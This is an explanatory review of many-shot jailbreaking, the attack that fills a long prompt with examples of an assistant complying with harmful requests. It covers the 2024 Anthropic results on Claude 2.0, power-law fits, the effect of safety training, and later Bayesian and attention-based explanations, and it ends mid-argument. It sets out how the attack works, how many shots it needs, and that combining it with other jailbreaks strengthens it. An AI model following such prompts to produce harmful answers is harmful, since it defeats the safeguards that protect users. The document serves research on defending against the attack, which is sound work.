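# Safety training and the power law of many-shot jailbreaking: a shifted intercept, an unchanged exponent

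## Many-shot jailbreaking and its power law, as measured in 2024

Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack on large language models. The attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant answering questions it should refuse, then puts the real question at the end, expecting the model to continue the pattern. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024), a study led from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, measured how the attack strengthens as examples are added. The attack's strength followed a power law, a curve defined by an intercept (its starting height) and an exponent (its steepness). Safety training shifted the intercept but left the exponent about the same, so the attack needed more examples but still worked.

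### Learning from a prompt

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its developer first trains it by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, on a vast body of text. After this first stage, the model will continue almost any text with more of the same, including harmful text, so developers train it further. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of existing good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and training rewards those that a scoring system rates highly. Safety training is the part of this further training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave well. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful response despite this training.

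A prompt can give a model a new task without changing its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They put some worked examples of a task in the prompt, followed by a new case, and GPT-3 completed the new case in the same pattern. This is called in-context learning, and each example is called a shot. Performance improved with more shots, and larger models gained more from them. The context window, which is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once, limited the number of shots. GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens typically held between 10 and 100 examples.

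In-context learning can also teach a model to comply with harmful requests. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave models between 1 and 20 examples, or shots, of an assistant complying with such requests, followed by a new request from AdvBench, a standard set of about 500. GPT-4 complied with none of the requests at one shot, 1% at five, 46% at ten and 81% at twenty. Vicuna, a small open model, went from 8% at one shot to 87% at ten. The small models could not be tested at 20 shots because their 4,096-token context windows held at most 15. Llama 2 had room for only 10 because its long system prompt took up much of the window.

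That limit soon went away. At the start of 2023, a typical context window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay (Anthropic, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, 2024). In May 2023, Claude's window grew from 9,000 tokens to 100,000 (Anthropic, *Introducing 100K Context Windows*, 2023). By November, GPT-4 Turbo had 128,000 and Claude 2.1 had 200,000 (Willison, *Introducing Claude 2.1*, 2023). By April 2024, some models could take a million or more. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the longest windows have grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023. Million-token windows have since become ordinary, and five leading models reached that length in a single quarter of early 2026 (aicentral, *The million token models*).

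### Success rates on Claude 2.0

Anil and colleagues extended the few-shot attack to these larger windows, using up to 256 shots. They ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0 and used three kinds of test. The first used requests that break the usage policies of large AI companies, in four categories. The second used yes-or-no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy. The third used harmless questions and tested whether the model would insult the person asking.

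Their first measure was the attack success rate, the share of sampled responses that a classifier judges harmful. For the policy-breaking requests the classifier was Claude 2.0 itself, working from about a dozen examples labelled by hand. On 2,000 further hand-labelled responses it was right about 98% of the time, so errors in the labelling can hardly account for the rise in these results:

| Shots | Deceptive | Violent or hateful | Illegal or regulated goods | Discrimination |
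|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.78% |
| 8 | 1.17% | 0.39% | 0.00% | 0.78% |
| 16 | 5.86% | 0.00% | 0.39% | 1.95% |
| 32 | 18.36% | 3.91% | 11.72% | 8.20% |
| 64 | 36.72% | 13.67% | 31.25% | 33.20% |
| 128 | 51.17% | 28.91% | 39.84% | 64.45% |
| 205 | 72.66% | 39.06% | 57.42% | 67.58% |

Five or ten examples had almost no effect on Claude 2.0, so a tester who stopped there would have called it safe against the attack. The attack's success rates were still rising at the longest prompts, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens.

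The attack needed fewer shots on the other tests. On insults, its success rate passed 50% at around 8 shots and 90% at 256. On the psychopathy questions, about 128 shots were enough to make all five models tested (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) give the harmful answer almost every time. A separate part of the team, using its own code, then tried the attack on HarmBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks. At 128 shots it succeeded on Claude 2.0 31% of the time, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack on that model reported by HarmBench's creators.

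### A measure that registers rare events

Success rates are a poor guide to the attack's effectiveness when they are near zero. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that each entry comes from 256 sampled responses and that 0.39% represents one harmful response. From 1 shot to 16, every entry for violent or hateful requests is zero except one, which is 0.39%. The probability of a harmful response could have grown tenfold over that range without a visible change in the success rate.

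For this reason Anil and colleagues based their scaling analysis on a second measure, the negative log-likelihood (NLL). The NLL of a response with probability p is −ln p, so a response with probability 1 has an NLL of 0, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.6. A lower NLL means a more likely response, which is worse when the response is harmful. Instead of having the model write an answer, the researchers supply a harmful one, record the probability the model gives to each of its tokens, add up the negative logarithms, and average the totals over many questions. A rise in probability from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand lowers the NLL by 2.3, but no sample of practical size would detect it.

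Calculating the NLL requires access to a model's output probabilities, so the comparison leaves out Google DeepMind's models, which did not provide them. The NLL converts directly into a success rate for a yes-or-no question, but not for an answer several sentences long, because it measures the probability of one exact wording and a model could give a harmful answer in many others. On the policy-breaking requests, the NLLs were still in the hundreds at 64 shots, even though Claude 2.0 was already giving harmful answers to about a third of the requests in three of the four categories. The threshold for a dangerously low NLL therefore differs from one test to another.

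### The power law

Plotted against the number of shots n, the average NLL followed the same form on every one of the harmful tasks:

NLL = C · n^(−α) + K

C sets the height of the curve, and a higher C means that harmful responses are less likely when there are few shots. The exponent α sets how quickly added shots lower the NLL. Each doubling of n multiplies the first term by 2^(−α), which is 0.71 when α is 0.5 and 0.93 when α is 0.1. K is the value the NLL approaches as the number of shots grows without limit. If K is zero, the probability of the harmful response tends to 1.

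When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log NLL = log C − α · log n

This equation gives a straight line on a log-log plot, where each step along either axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor. The line has slope −α and starts at height log C, its intercept. A positive K makes the line bend and level off towards the right.

Anil and colleagues describe the intercept as the "zero-shot" likelihood of a successful attack, meaning the likelihood with no examples at all. That is loose. A logarithmic axis has no zero, and the formula gives an infinite NLL at n = 0. The line starts at n = 1, where n^(−α) equals 1, so with K at zero C is the one-shot value. An appendix to their paper offers a variant that does cover the case of no examples:

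NLL = C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

Here n_c is an additional fitted constant. The variant has the finite value C + K at n = 0 and behaves like the ordinary power law when n is much larger than n_c. It fit the psychopathy results for an older family of models well, even at small n, though according to the paper this may be because of the extra constant.

The exponent was similar across the four categories of policy-breaking request, despite their different content. Changing how the prompt labeled its speakers shifted the intercept substantially but changed the exponent very little. Within the Claude 2.0 family, however, larger models had larger exponents, so the attack strengthened faster as shots were added. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) also found the power law in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, so it is not specific to Anthropic's models.

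The power law also appears on harmless tasks. Anil and colleagues gave the Claude 2.0 base model increasing numbers of examples from six ordinary question-answering datasets, on subjects including trivia, logic and common sense. The NLL of the target answers again fell as a power law in the number of shots, which they took as some evidence that the attack and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism.

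Earlier work had found similar power laws in ordinary text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) noted that a model's loss, its average NLL per token, falls roughly as a power law in the token's position in the context. *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023) fitted a power law plus a constant to loss against context length. In its 70-billion-parameter model, doubling the context multiplied the part of the loss above the constant by about 0.7, which corresponds to an exponent near 0.5. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) reported significant gains on a wide variety of tasks from hundreds or thousands of examples, so a developer who shortened the context window to stop the attack would lose a useful capability.

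### How many shots an attack needs

Suppose that an attack becomes dangerous once the NLL has fallen to some threshold t, and that K is zero. The number of shots required, n*, is the value of n at which the curve meets the threshold:

C · n*^(−α) = t, and so n* = (C/t)^(1/α)

If C = 10, t = 1 and α = 0.5, then n* is 10 squared, or 100 shots. Doubling C to 20 makes the model safer by raising n* to 20 squared, or 400 shots. Halving α to 0.25 and leaving C at 10 also makes it safer, raising n* to 10 to the fourth power, or 10,000 shots.

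The longest prompts for the policy-breaking requests contained 205 shots in nearly 70,000 tokens, or roughly 340 tokens per shot. At that rate, 100 shots take up 34,000 tokens and 400 shots about 136,000. Claude's context window was too small for 400 shots in May 2023 but large enough by that November. A prompt with 10,000 shots would need about 3.4 million tokens, which would not fit in a million-token window.

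Raising C can have a much larger effect than in this example, because doubling C multiplies n* by 2^(1/α), which grows rapidly as α shrinks. At α = 0.5 the factor is 4. At α = 0.1 it is 1,024, so an attack that used to need 10 shots now needs 10,240, or about 3.5 million tokens. Exponents this small are plausible for long answers. Anil and colleagues plot the NLLs for the policy-breaking requests on an axis marked from 400 to 560, over a range of 1 to 64 shots. A straight line from the top mark to the bottom one over that range would have an exponent of about 0.08.

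Shifting only the intercept can therefore delay the attack for a long time. The length of the delay depends partly on how fast context windows grow. At the 30-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured, windows would take about two years to offset a 1,024-fold increase in required shots. If they stay near a million tokens, the attack stays out of reach. The same sensitivity to the intercept also helps the attacker, because with α at 0.1, any change to the prompt that lowers C by a tenth cuts the required shots to about a third.

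If the floor K is above zero, the threshold formula becomes n* = (C/(t − K))^(1/α), and n* grows without limit as K approaches t. If K equals or exceeds t, no number of shots brings the NLL down to the threshold t, whatever C and α are.

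## The 2024 experiments on supervised and reinforcement learning

Anil and colleagues ran three sets of experiments to see whether safety training changes the power law's intercept (set by C), its exponent α or its floor K. The first used ordinary safety training. The other two used targeted training, which teaches the model to respond well to many-shot attacks by including them in the training data. In all three the intercept rose and the exponent did not fall, and the researchers saw no significant shift in K.

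They measured the attack's curve at a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Their main plots of harmful answers cover these:

| Training | Answers tested | Checkpoints | NLLs marked on the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised | Insults | 10% to 100% of training | 100 to 120 |
| Ordinary reinforcement | Insults | 20% to 80% of training | 100 to 160 |
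| Ordinary reinforcement | Deception | 30% to 100% of training | 510 to 570 |
| Targeted supervised | Harmful answers | 0 to 1,073 million tokens | 250 to 310 |
| Targeted reinforcement | Harmful answers | 0 to 200 steps | 250 to 330 |

### Ordinary safety training

A developer's simplest response to the attack would be more of its usual training. Anil and colleagues tested this with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on general conversations between people and an assistant. As training went on, the curves of NLL against the number of shots moved up. A rise of 10 in the NLL makes the exact answer about 22,000 times less likely, so even a small gap between curves is a large change in probability. But the later curves fell about as steeply as the earlier ones.

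In one caption, Anil and colleagues mistakenly write that supervised and reinforcement learning "decrease the intercept of the power law". Elsewhere they write that training increases the intercept, and their plots show the negative log-likelihood rising. The mistake may come from their habit of calling the intercept a likelihood, since the likelihood of a harmful answer does fall.

The researchers also checked whether the rise was a side effect of reinforcement learning with little connection to safety. A language model scores each possible next token, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Dividing all the scores by a number called the temperature spreads the probability more evenly if the number is above 1 and concentrates it on the most likely tokens if the number is below 1. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect as a change of temperature. If it concentrated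 the probabilities, unlikely answers of every kind would become less likely, and their NLLs would grow by roughly a constant factor. On a log-log plot, that would raise the line without changing its slope, which is the pattern the researchers had found.

The researchers recalculated the insult curve for Claude 2.0 at six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. If reinforcement learning had raised the curve mainly by concentrating probability on fewer responses, a higher temperature should have undone most of the rise. The best setting, 1.3, undid only a small part of it, so concentration can explain at most part of the shift.

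### Supervised training on the attack

General conversations contain few or no many-shot attacks, so a model might never have learned to resist them. For the second set of experiments, Anil and colleagues built training data from attacks of 1 to 10 shots, each ending in a good response. They wanted the model to respond well regardless of what came earlier in the prompt, while keeping its ability to use long prompts.

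Each training prompt had three parts that could be benign or harmful: the example questions, the example answers and the final question. The researchers used all eight combinations, including harmful example answers to benign questions. The final answer was always benign. The benign answers came from existing datasets, and a model trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm wrote the harmful ones.

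The tests used between 1 and 30 shots, up to three times as many as the longest training prompt. In two of the four tests, the example answers were harmful, and the researchers measured the negative log-likelihood of another harmful answer. After about a billion tokens of training, the intercept was higher, but the researchers described the exponent as "largely unaffected".

The other two tests were controls, in which the example answers were benign and the researchers measured the NLL of another benign answer. Before training, the examples made that answer more likely, but after enough training they had no effect and the slope went to zero.

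This control makes the main result more convincing because it shows that training can flatten a slope and that a flat slope is visible over only 30 shots. Anil and colleagues explain that the model had already learned what benign answers look like, so the benign examples had nothing to add. The flat slope does not mean that the model had stopped learning from its prompts. Harmful examples still had something to add, and training on the opposite behavior did little to weaken their effect.

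### Reinforcement learning on the attack

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model good responses but does not penalize its bad ones. Reinforcement learning can penalize them, which made it a natural next step. At the start of training, the attack may still get the model to write harmful answers. A preference model, a second model trained to score responses, then gives those answers low scores.

Anil and colleagues kept the general training material that encourages helpfulness and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with attacks of up to 10 shots. Varying the share of attacks in the mix, up to half, made no qualitative difference. They ran this experiment on a smaller model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. They called it Claude Instant in the first version of their paper, from April 2024, and a smaller Claude 2.0 model in the later conference version. Larger models in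 that family had larger exponents, so the full-sized model might have been harder to protect.

Reinforcement learning gave the same result as supervised training. The intercept for harmful answers rose over 200 steps, and the exponent stayed about the same. The slope for benign answers again went to zero.

One difference was that the intercept for benign answers also rose after reinforcement learning. Anil and colleagues suggest that the training had moved the model towards different wording, which lowered the probability of the benign answers written in advance for the test. This is more plausible than the model having become less willing to behave well. The same change in wording could account for part of the rise for harmful answers, in which case the intercept overstates how much safer the model became.

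### A delay, with a concession

Anil and colleagues concluded that none of this training gives long-term protection. In their summary for Anthropic's website, they wrote that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak". They thought an effective fix would have to lower the exponent or raise K.

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" concedes that a higher intercept "might suffice for bounded-context models deployed in production", because the number of shots needed for a jailbreak grows so quickly with the intercept.

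The researchers doubt this defence because an attacker can lower the intercept again. For example, relabelling the speakers in the prompt appeared to make the attack stronger. They also combined many-shot prompts with two published jailbreaks. The first, which sets a model's aim of being helpful against its aim of being safe, raised the probability of a harmful answer at every length they tested. The second, an optimized string of tokens, had a large effect with no examples but a much smaller one in longer prompts. These results support the objection, though not every added jailbreak shifts the whole curve.

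"Many-shot Jailbreaking" leaves open the possibility that "qualitative changes to existing finetuning pipelines" might do better, although the researchers expected it to be difficult to make such changes without damaging the model in other ways. Schaeffer, one of the co-authors, was blunter in a version of the public announcement, writing that fine-tuning raises the number of shots needed but keeps "the same scaling laws".

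### Thirty shots and no error bars

The claim that training fails at long enough context lengths is extrapolated from curves that stop at a few dozen shots. This limitation matters little for ordinary safety training, because the attack still worked at 205 shots on Claude 2.0, which had been through the full safety training process.

There is no such evidence for targeted training. The paper's plots for it show NLLs, not success rates, and the supervised tests end at 30 shots. The summary on Anthropic's website states that harmful outputs "eventually appeared" after fine-tuning, but gives no figures for how often or at what length. The training attacks also had at most 10 shots. A model might learn something different from attacks of 50 or 500 shots, so the experiments are weak evidence about training on longer attacks.

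The paper has no table of fitted exponents for the training curves and no error bars. In their NeurIPS conference checklist, Anil and colleagues explain that they were describing qualitative trends and that, with a fixed computing budget, they thought it more valuable to show the trend on several datasets than to measure one precisely. That approach is reasonable for showing that a power law exists, but less suited to showing that its exponent stayed the same, because a reader cannot tell an unchanged exponent from one that fell slightly.

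When the exponent is small, a slight fall in it could greatly increase the number of shots needed to reach a given NLL. A straight line that dropped from 120 to 100 between 2 and 32 shots, the whole marked range of the first plot, would have an exponent of only about 0.07. If two lines both started at 120 at 2 shots, one with an exponent of 0.06 and the other with 0.05, they would be at about 102 and 104 at 32 shots. But the first would reach an NLL of 80 at about 1,700 shots, and the second at about 6,650.

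The researchers' sampling method reduces this problem. A single pass over a long prompt gives the NLL of every answer in it, from the first, which has no examples before it, to the last. They used this to calculate the points along each curve from largely the same questions and answers. This introduces some bias but removes much of the random difference between neighbouring points, so the slopes should be steadier than if each point came from 500 or so unrelated questions.

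### The NLL of one fixed answer

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures the probability of one exact wording, so it can stay high even when the attack usually works. On the insult plots it is about 100 or more, and an NLL of 100 means a probability of roughly 4 in 10^44. Yet Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time at around 8 shots. Most of the NLL therefore reflects the choice of words rather than whether the model gives an insult.

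This makes the curves a poor guide to how often the attack succeeds after training. A model often shows within its first few words whether it will refuse. Suppose training added 10 to the NLL of the words that begin a harmful answer. That opening would become about 22,000 times less likely, but the NLL of the whole answer would rise only from, say, 120 to 130. Training that changed only the model's word choice could produce the same rise without preventing any harmful answers.

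### A floor can look like a small exponent

The fixed wording also makes the exponent harder to interpret. A model can learn from the examples to be insulting, but it cannot predict from them exactly which insult comes next. Some of the NLL, represented by K in the formula, should therefore remain no matter how many shots the prompt contains.

Suppose that the true curve is 40·n^(−0.5) + 100. It falls from 140 at 1 shot to 110 at 16. Someone who assumed that K was zero and drew a straight log-log line through those two points would get an exponent of about 0.09, although the part of the NLL that responds to examples has an exponent of 0.5. The table compares that line with the true curve, and with a second curve whose floor is 20 higher:

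| Shots | 40·n^(−0.5) + 100 | Line fitted with K = 0 | 40·n^(−0.5) + 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 140 | 160 |
| 4 | 120 | 124 | 140 |
| 16 | 110 | 110 | 130 |
| 256 | 102.5 | 86 | 122.5 |

The fitted line stays within about 4 of the true curve up to 16 shots. By 256 shots it is 16 too low and still falling, while the true curve has almost reached its floor. Predicting how the attack behaves in very long prompts therefore depends on a constant that is hard to estimate from short ones.

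In the last column, raising the floor K from 100 to 120 moves the whole curve up, and a line fitted with K at zero has an exponent of about 0.07 instead of 0.09. On a plot without error bars, that would look much like the training result, a higher intercept with a nearly unchanged slope. A higher floor, however, is one of the two changes that Anil and colleagues wanted to see. They report that K did not shift significantly during supervised or reinforcement learning, but they give no fitted values, and a few dozen shots are not many for telling a change in K from a change in C.

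A high floor would not by itself make a model safe. If K comes entirely from variation in wording, a model at its floor can still give a harmful answer every time. The power law is also not the only formula that fits such curves. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) matched the accuracy of existing scaling laws with a different formula.

### Replication of the attack, but not of the training result

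The HarmBench test is the closest thing to a replication in the paper, and Anil and colleagues call it an unofficial one. They ran it through Anthropic's public interface on 200 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 agreed with the labels from HarmBench's creators on 91% of a set of 200,000 responses. Combining the attack with other jailbreaks raised its success rate from 31% to about 40%.

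These results confirm that the attack works and that other jailbreaks can strengthen it, but they don't show how training affects the exponent, because the team tested one finished model and trained nothing. Outsiders cannot repeat the 2024 training experiments because the models, data and code are proprietary, but they can run similar experiments on open models. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B using attacks of 8 to 65 shots and found that fine-tuning flattened the slopes, for which it reported confidence intervals.

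## Explanations of the unchanged exponent, 2024 to 2026

Researchers have offered several explanations of why safety training raised the power law's intercept without changing its exponent. Most start from the idea that a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of speaker, and that its prompt determines which kind it imitates. On this view, safety training makes the model less likely to start by imitating a harmful speaker, but a long run of examples can still lead it to imitate one.

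### Rare behavior and long prompts

This idea is older than many-shot jailbreaking. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) described a model's output as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. Safety training reduces the starting weight of the bad component, known as its prior. A prompt then changes the weights according to Bayes' theorem. Each sentence in the prompt multiplies the odds of the bad component by the probability that the bad component would produce that sentence, divided by the probability that the good one would.

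Wolf and colleagues proved that if the prior is above zero and the components differ enough, some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly as the bad component alone. A prompt with this many sentences is enough:

(1/d) · [ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

Here w is the prior, d is a lower bound on the average evidence per sentence (the logarithm of the ratio above), and ε is how far the model's behavior may fall short of the bad component's.

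The number of shots an attack needs depends on the logarithm of the prior probability of a bad persona, so even a large cut in that prior adds few shots. Suppose each shot doubles the odds of the bad persona. If the prior is 1 in 100, the odds start at 1 to 99 and become even after about 7 shots. If it is 1 in 100,000, they become even after about 17. Making the persona a thousand times rarer therefore adds about ten shots, however many the attack needed before.

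Under a power law, the same cut instead multiplies the number of shots the attack needs. It raises the persona's NLL at the start from 4.6 to 11.5, a factor of 2.5. If C rose by that factor and α were 0.5, the attack would need about six times as many shots, so one that used to take 200 would take about 1,250. Whether safety training gives useful protection therefore depends heavily on which law is right.

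The theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt exists, but that prompt may not be a list of questions and answers. The theorem also assumes that the model is such a mixture. Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model from Meta. They fine-tuned a copy to behave badly, as a stand-in for the bad component, and fed its text to the original. The original began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to the predicted length.

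They also estimated that a sentence carried about five times as much evidence in the chat model as in the same model before safety training. They conjectured that reinforcement learning makes bad behavior rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to bring back. In the formula, a fivefold rise in d would cancel a fivefold rise in ln(1/w). The 2024 training curves did not become noticeably steeper, so they show no clear sign of such a rise in d.

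### An attention head that averages the shots

Anil and colleagues offered a different explanation, based on how a transformer, the standard design for language models, might process the shots. In their toy model, the early layers gather each shot's information onto its last token. In a middle layer, a single attention head, which collects information from earlier tokens, averages over the shots with equal weight. The remaining layers use that average to answer the final question.

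An average of n random shots typically differs from its long-run value by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The later layers turn the average into a probability of a harmful answer. To a first approximation, errors in the average cancel out, because they are as likely to raise the probability as to lower it. The remaining effect depends on the squared error, which shrinks as 1/n. The expected success rate therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1. The head also attends to the token that marks the start of the prompt, and that token's share of the attention shrinks as 1/n too.

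This would explain the training results. The later layers determine the limit and how far the curve starts from it, but the 1/n comes from the averaging. Training that changed only the later layers could change C and K but would leave α at 1.

The toy model does not account for measured exponents other than 1, such as the exponent near 0.5 in the power law that earlier researchers fitted to ordinary text. It also does not explain why larger Claude 2.0 models had larger exponents on many tasks.

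Anil and colleagues complicate that finding in an appendix. They tested an older family of models, with up to 52 billion weights, on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). On both, a single exponent fitted models of every size, and only the floor varied with size. A high floor can look like a small exponent, so some of the apparent effect of size on the exponent may be an effect on the floor. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the single-exponent formula did not fit the psychopathy questions, where a yes-or-no answer leaves little room for a floor.

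Arora and colleagues reject the toy model for another reason. They argue that curves that level off at both very few and very many shots fit real models better than a power law, which levels off only at very many. Because the toy model predicts a power law, they conclude that it cannot be the real mechanism. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the 1/n result is an approximation for large n, not a prediction about the first few shots, and the differences in fit on real models were small.

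### A Bayesian scaling law

Arora and colleagues turned the mixture idea into a formula that they could fit to data. For two competing tasks, the probability that the model gives to the next correct answer after n shots is

p(n) = [w·A^(en+1) + (1 − w)·B^(en+1)] / [w·A^(en) + (1 − w)·B^(en)]

Here w is the prior probability of the task the shots demonstrate. A is the probability of an example under that task, and B is its probability under the alternative. The efficiency coefficient e lets a shot count for more or less than one full update. Each shot multiplies the odds of the demonstrated task by (A/B)^e, which is 2 in the doubling example above. As n grows, p approaches A, so the NLL has a floor at −ln A.

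In the formula, training might lower only w, making a harmful task a less likely starting point, or it might also change A and B, the model's knowledge of the tasks. Lowering w alone delays the attack, while lowering A slows the build-up of evidence and raises the floor.

To check the formula, Arora and colleagues trained small models, with up to 114 million weights, on artificial sequences from five random processes in equal shares. The fitted priors came out roughly equal, as they should. They then compared the formula with three others: the power law, its bounded variant, and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped in the logarithm of n. The errors below are typical errors in the predicted probability, divided by the average probability:

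| Law | Synthetic data, all points | Synthetic data, predicted from the first 5% | Real models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |

A simplified version of the Bayesian law, with fewer parameters, was best at predicting behavior on long prompts from behavior on short ones, which is what a developer would want the law for. The full version, with a separate probability for every pair of tasks, had an error of 0.182, the worst of any. On seven instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, most differences between the laws were not statistically significant.

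Arora and colleagues next fine-tuned their small models on one of the five processes, to see what it would take to suppress the other four. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mainly changed the prior. Larger amounts also lowered the probabilities of examples from the suppressed processes, so the models' knowledge of them had changed too. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the prior shifted.

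They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO lowered the example probabilities for all five processes, even the favored one. It also changed the shape of the curves, and with enough DPO, every law fitted worse. These experiments count against the idea that training can only shift the starting point.

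Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, report related evidence from a larger model, the open OLMo 3.1 32B. They gave it prompts that mixed harmless examples with harmful ones. After supervised fine-tuning, adding harmless examples made the model more likely to comply with a harmful request. After DPO, a form of preference training, adding them no longer had this effect. Preference training had changed what the model picked up from its prompt, but this result concerns harmless examples and gives no exponent for harmful ones.

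Ordinary safety training seems to do less. Arora and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using three sets of personality questions and a many-shot test built from HarmBench. Base has had only the first stage of training, while Instruct has been trained further to follow instructions and behave safely. Instruct had lower priors on harmful behavior than Base, but its posterior, the probability of the harmful task after the examples, still rose until it levelled off, and the attack still worked. Arora and colleagues suggest that this later training may use too little computing power, compared with the first stage, to change more than the prior.

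That comparison covers only one pair of models, and its interpretation depends on the formula used. If a logistic curve fits equally well, calling one fitted constant a prior and another knowledge is an interpretation of the data. Arora and colleagues claim only that a Bayesian account is compatible with how models behave, and do not claim to have proved that models are Bayesian learners.

### Evidence that weakens as shots accumulate

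If every shot multiplied the odds of the bad persona by the same factor, the attack would start working abruptly. If each shot doubled the odds, for example, the probability of the bad persona would rise from 3% to 97% in ten shots. After that, the NLL would fall exponentially, much faster than a power law. Claude 2.0 changed far more gradually. The success rates that Anil and colleagues reported for deceptive requests imply that the odds of a harmful answer grew 3.6-fold between 16 and 32 shots, 2.6-fold between 32 and 64, and 1.8-fold between 64 and 128, even though each step added twice as many shots as the one before.

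Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, dealt with this by making each extra shot count for less. In their model, the logarithm of the odds is

ln(odds) = b + γ·n^(1−α)

where b is the logarithm of the prior odds, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly further shots lose force. The odds become even at n = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). They fitted this to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on five sets of persona questions, including psychopathy and narcissism, with up to 128 shots. Its predictions for data left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

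Their experiment also changed the prior directly through activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity to push it towards or away from some trait. Within a moderate range, steering added a constant to the log odds, as a change in b would. Steering the model away from a persona shifted the learning curve to the right, so the model needed more shots but still learned. This is good evidence that an intervention can change the starting point without changing the response to examples, as safety training appears to do.

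The work by Bigelow and colleagues is weaker evidence about why the power law exists, because the discount on later shots in their model does not follow from Bayes' theorem. They added it to match scaling that others had already measured. Their main tests also used questions with two possible answers and language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the high correlation may not carry over to long harmful answers.

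One possible reason for the discount is repetition. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, start from the simple law, in which every shot adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds, and then subtract a correction for examples that resemble each other. They also found that two clusters fitted the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text, better than one, three or four. This supports the idea that the model has a safe mode and a harmful mode, but a model that either refuses or complies might show two clusters however it learned from the examples.

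Dai and Patel used a still slower form in their analysis, with the logarithm of the odds rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of shots plus one. They chose it as a statistical tool and did not test it against other laws. The choice matters a great deal, however. The next table assumes in every row that the first shot doubles the odds:

| Growth of ln(odds) | Factor by which n shots multiply the odds | Shots to even odds, prior 1 in 100 | Shots to even odds, prior 1 in 100,000 |
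|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to n | 2^n | 7 | 17 |
| In proportion to √n | 2^√n | 44 | 276 |
| In proportion to ln(n + 1) | n + 1 | 98 | 99,998 |

At about 340 tokens per shot, 17 shots take up about 6,000 tokens, 276 about 94,000, and 99,998 about 34 million. The same reduction in the prior could provide almost no protection or make the attack too long for a million-token window.

Some findings fit poorly with any account that simply adds up evidence. Dai and Patel found that examples near the end of the prompt had much more influence than earlier ones. In a Bayesian calculation, the order of independent pieces of evidence makes no difference. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) found that the attack's success depended more on the prompt's length than on the number of shots. A model could still be roughly Bayesian if it gave recent text more weight, but a formula with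 n as its only input would then leave out an important factor, the position of each example.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes a rival account in which the examples in the prompt act like a small round of fine-tuning, gradually shifting the model's behavior. It draws on earlier mathematical work showing that a simplified form of attention can carry out gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in training. The two accounts may overlap, since a model could approximate Bayesian updating through a procedure like this.

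### Power laws produced by averaging

The power law may also come partly from how researchers average their results. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied a different attack, which repeats the same request many times. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The success rate averaged over many requests, however, often followed a power law. They proved that this happens when enough of the requests are very difficult, with single-attempt success rates distributed in a particular way near zero. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the averaged curve is only approximately a power law, with an exponent that drifts as attempts increase.

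The same thing could happen with shots, because the 2024 curves are averages over many questions. Suppose that each shot multiplies the odds of the bad persona by e^r, that r is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and that the NLL of the harmful answer is minus the logarithm of the persona's probability. Each question then follows the simple Bayesian law, but the average NLL after n shots, for n above about 20, is very nearly 12.2/n if the persona's prior is 1 in 100 and 67.9/n if it is 1 in 100,000.

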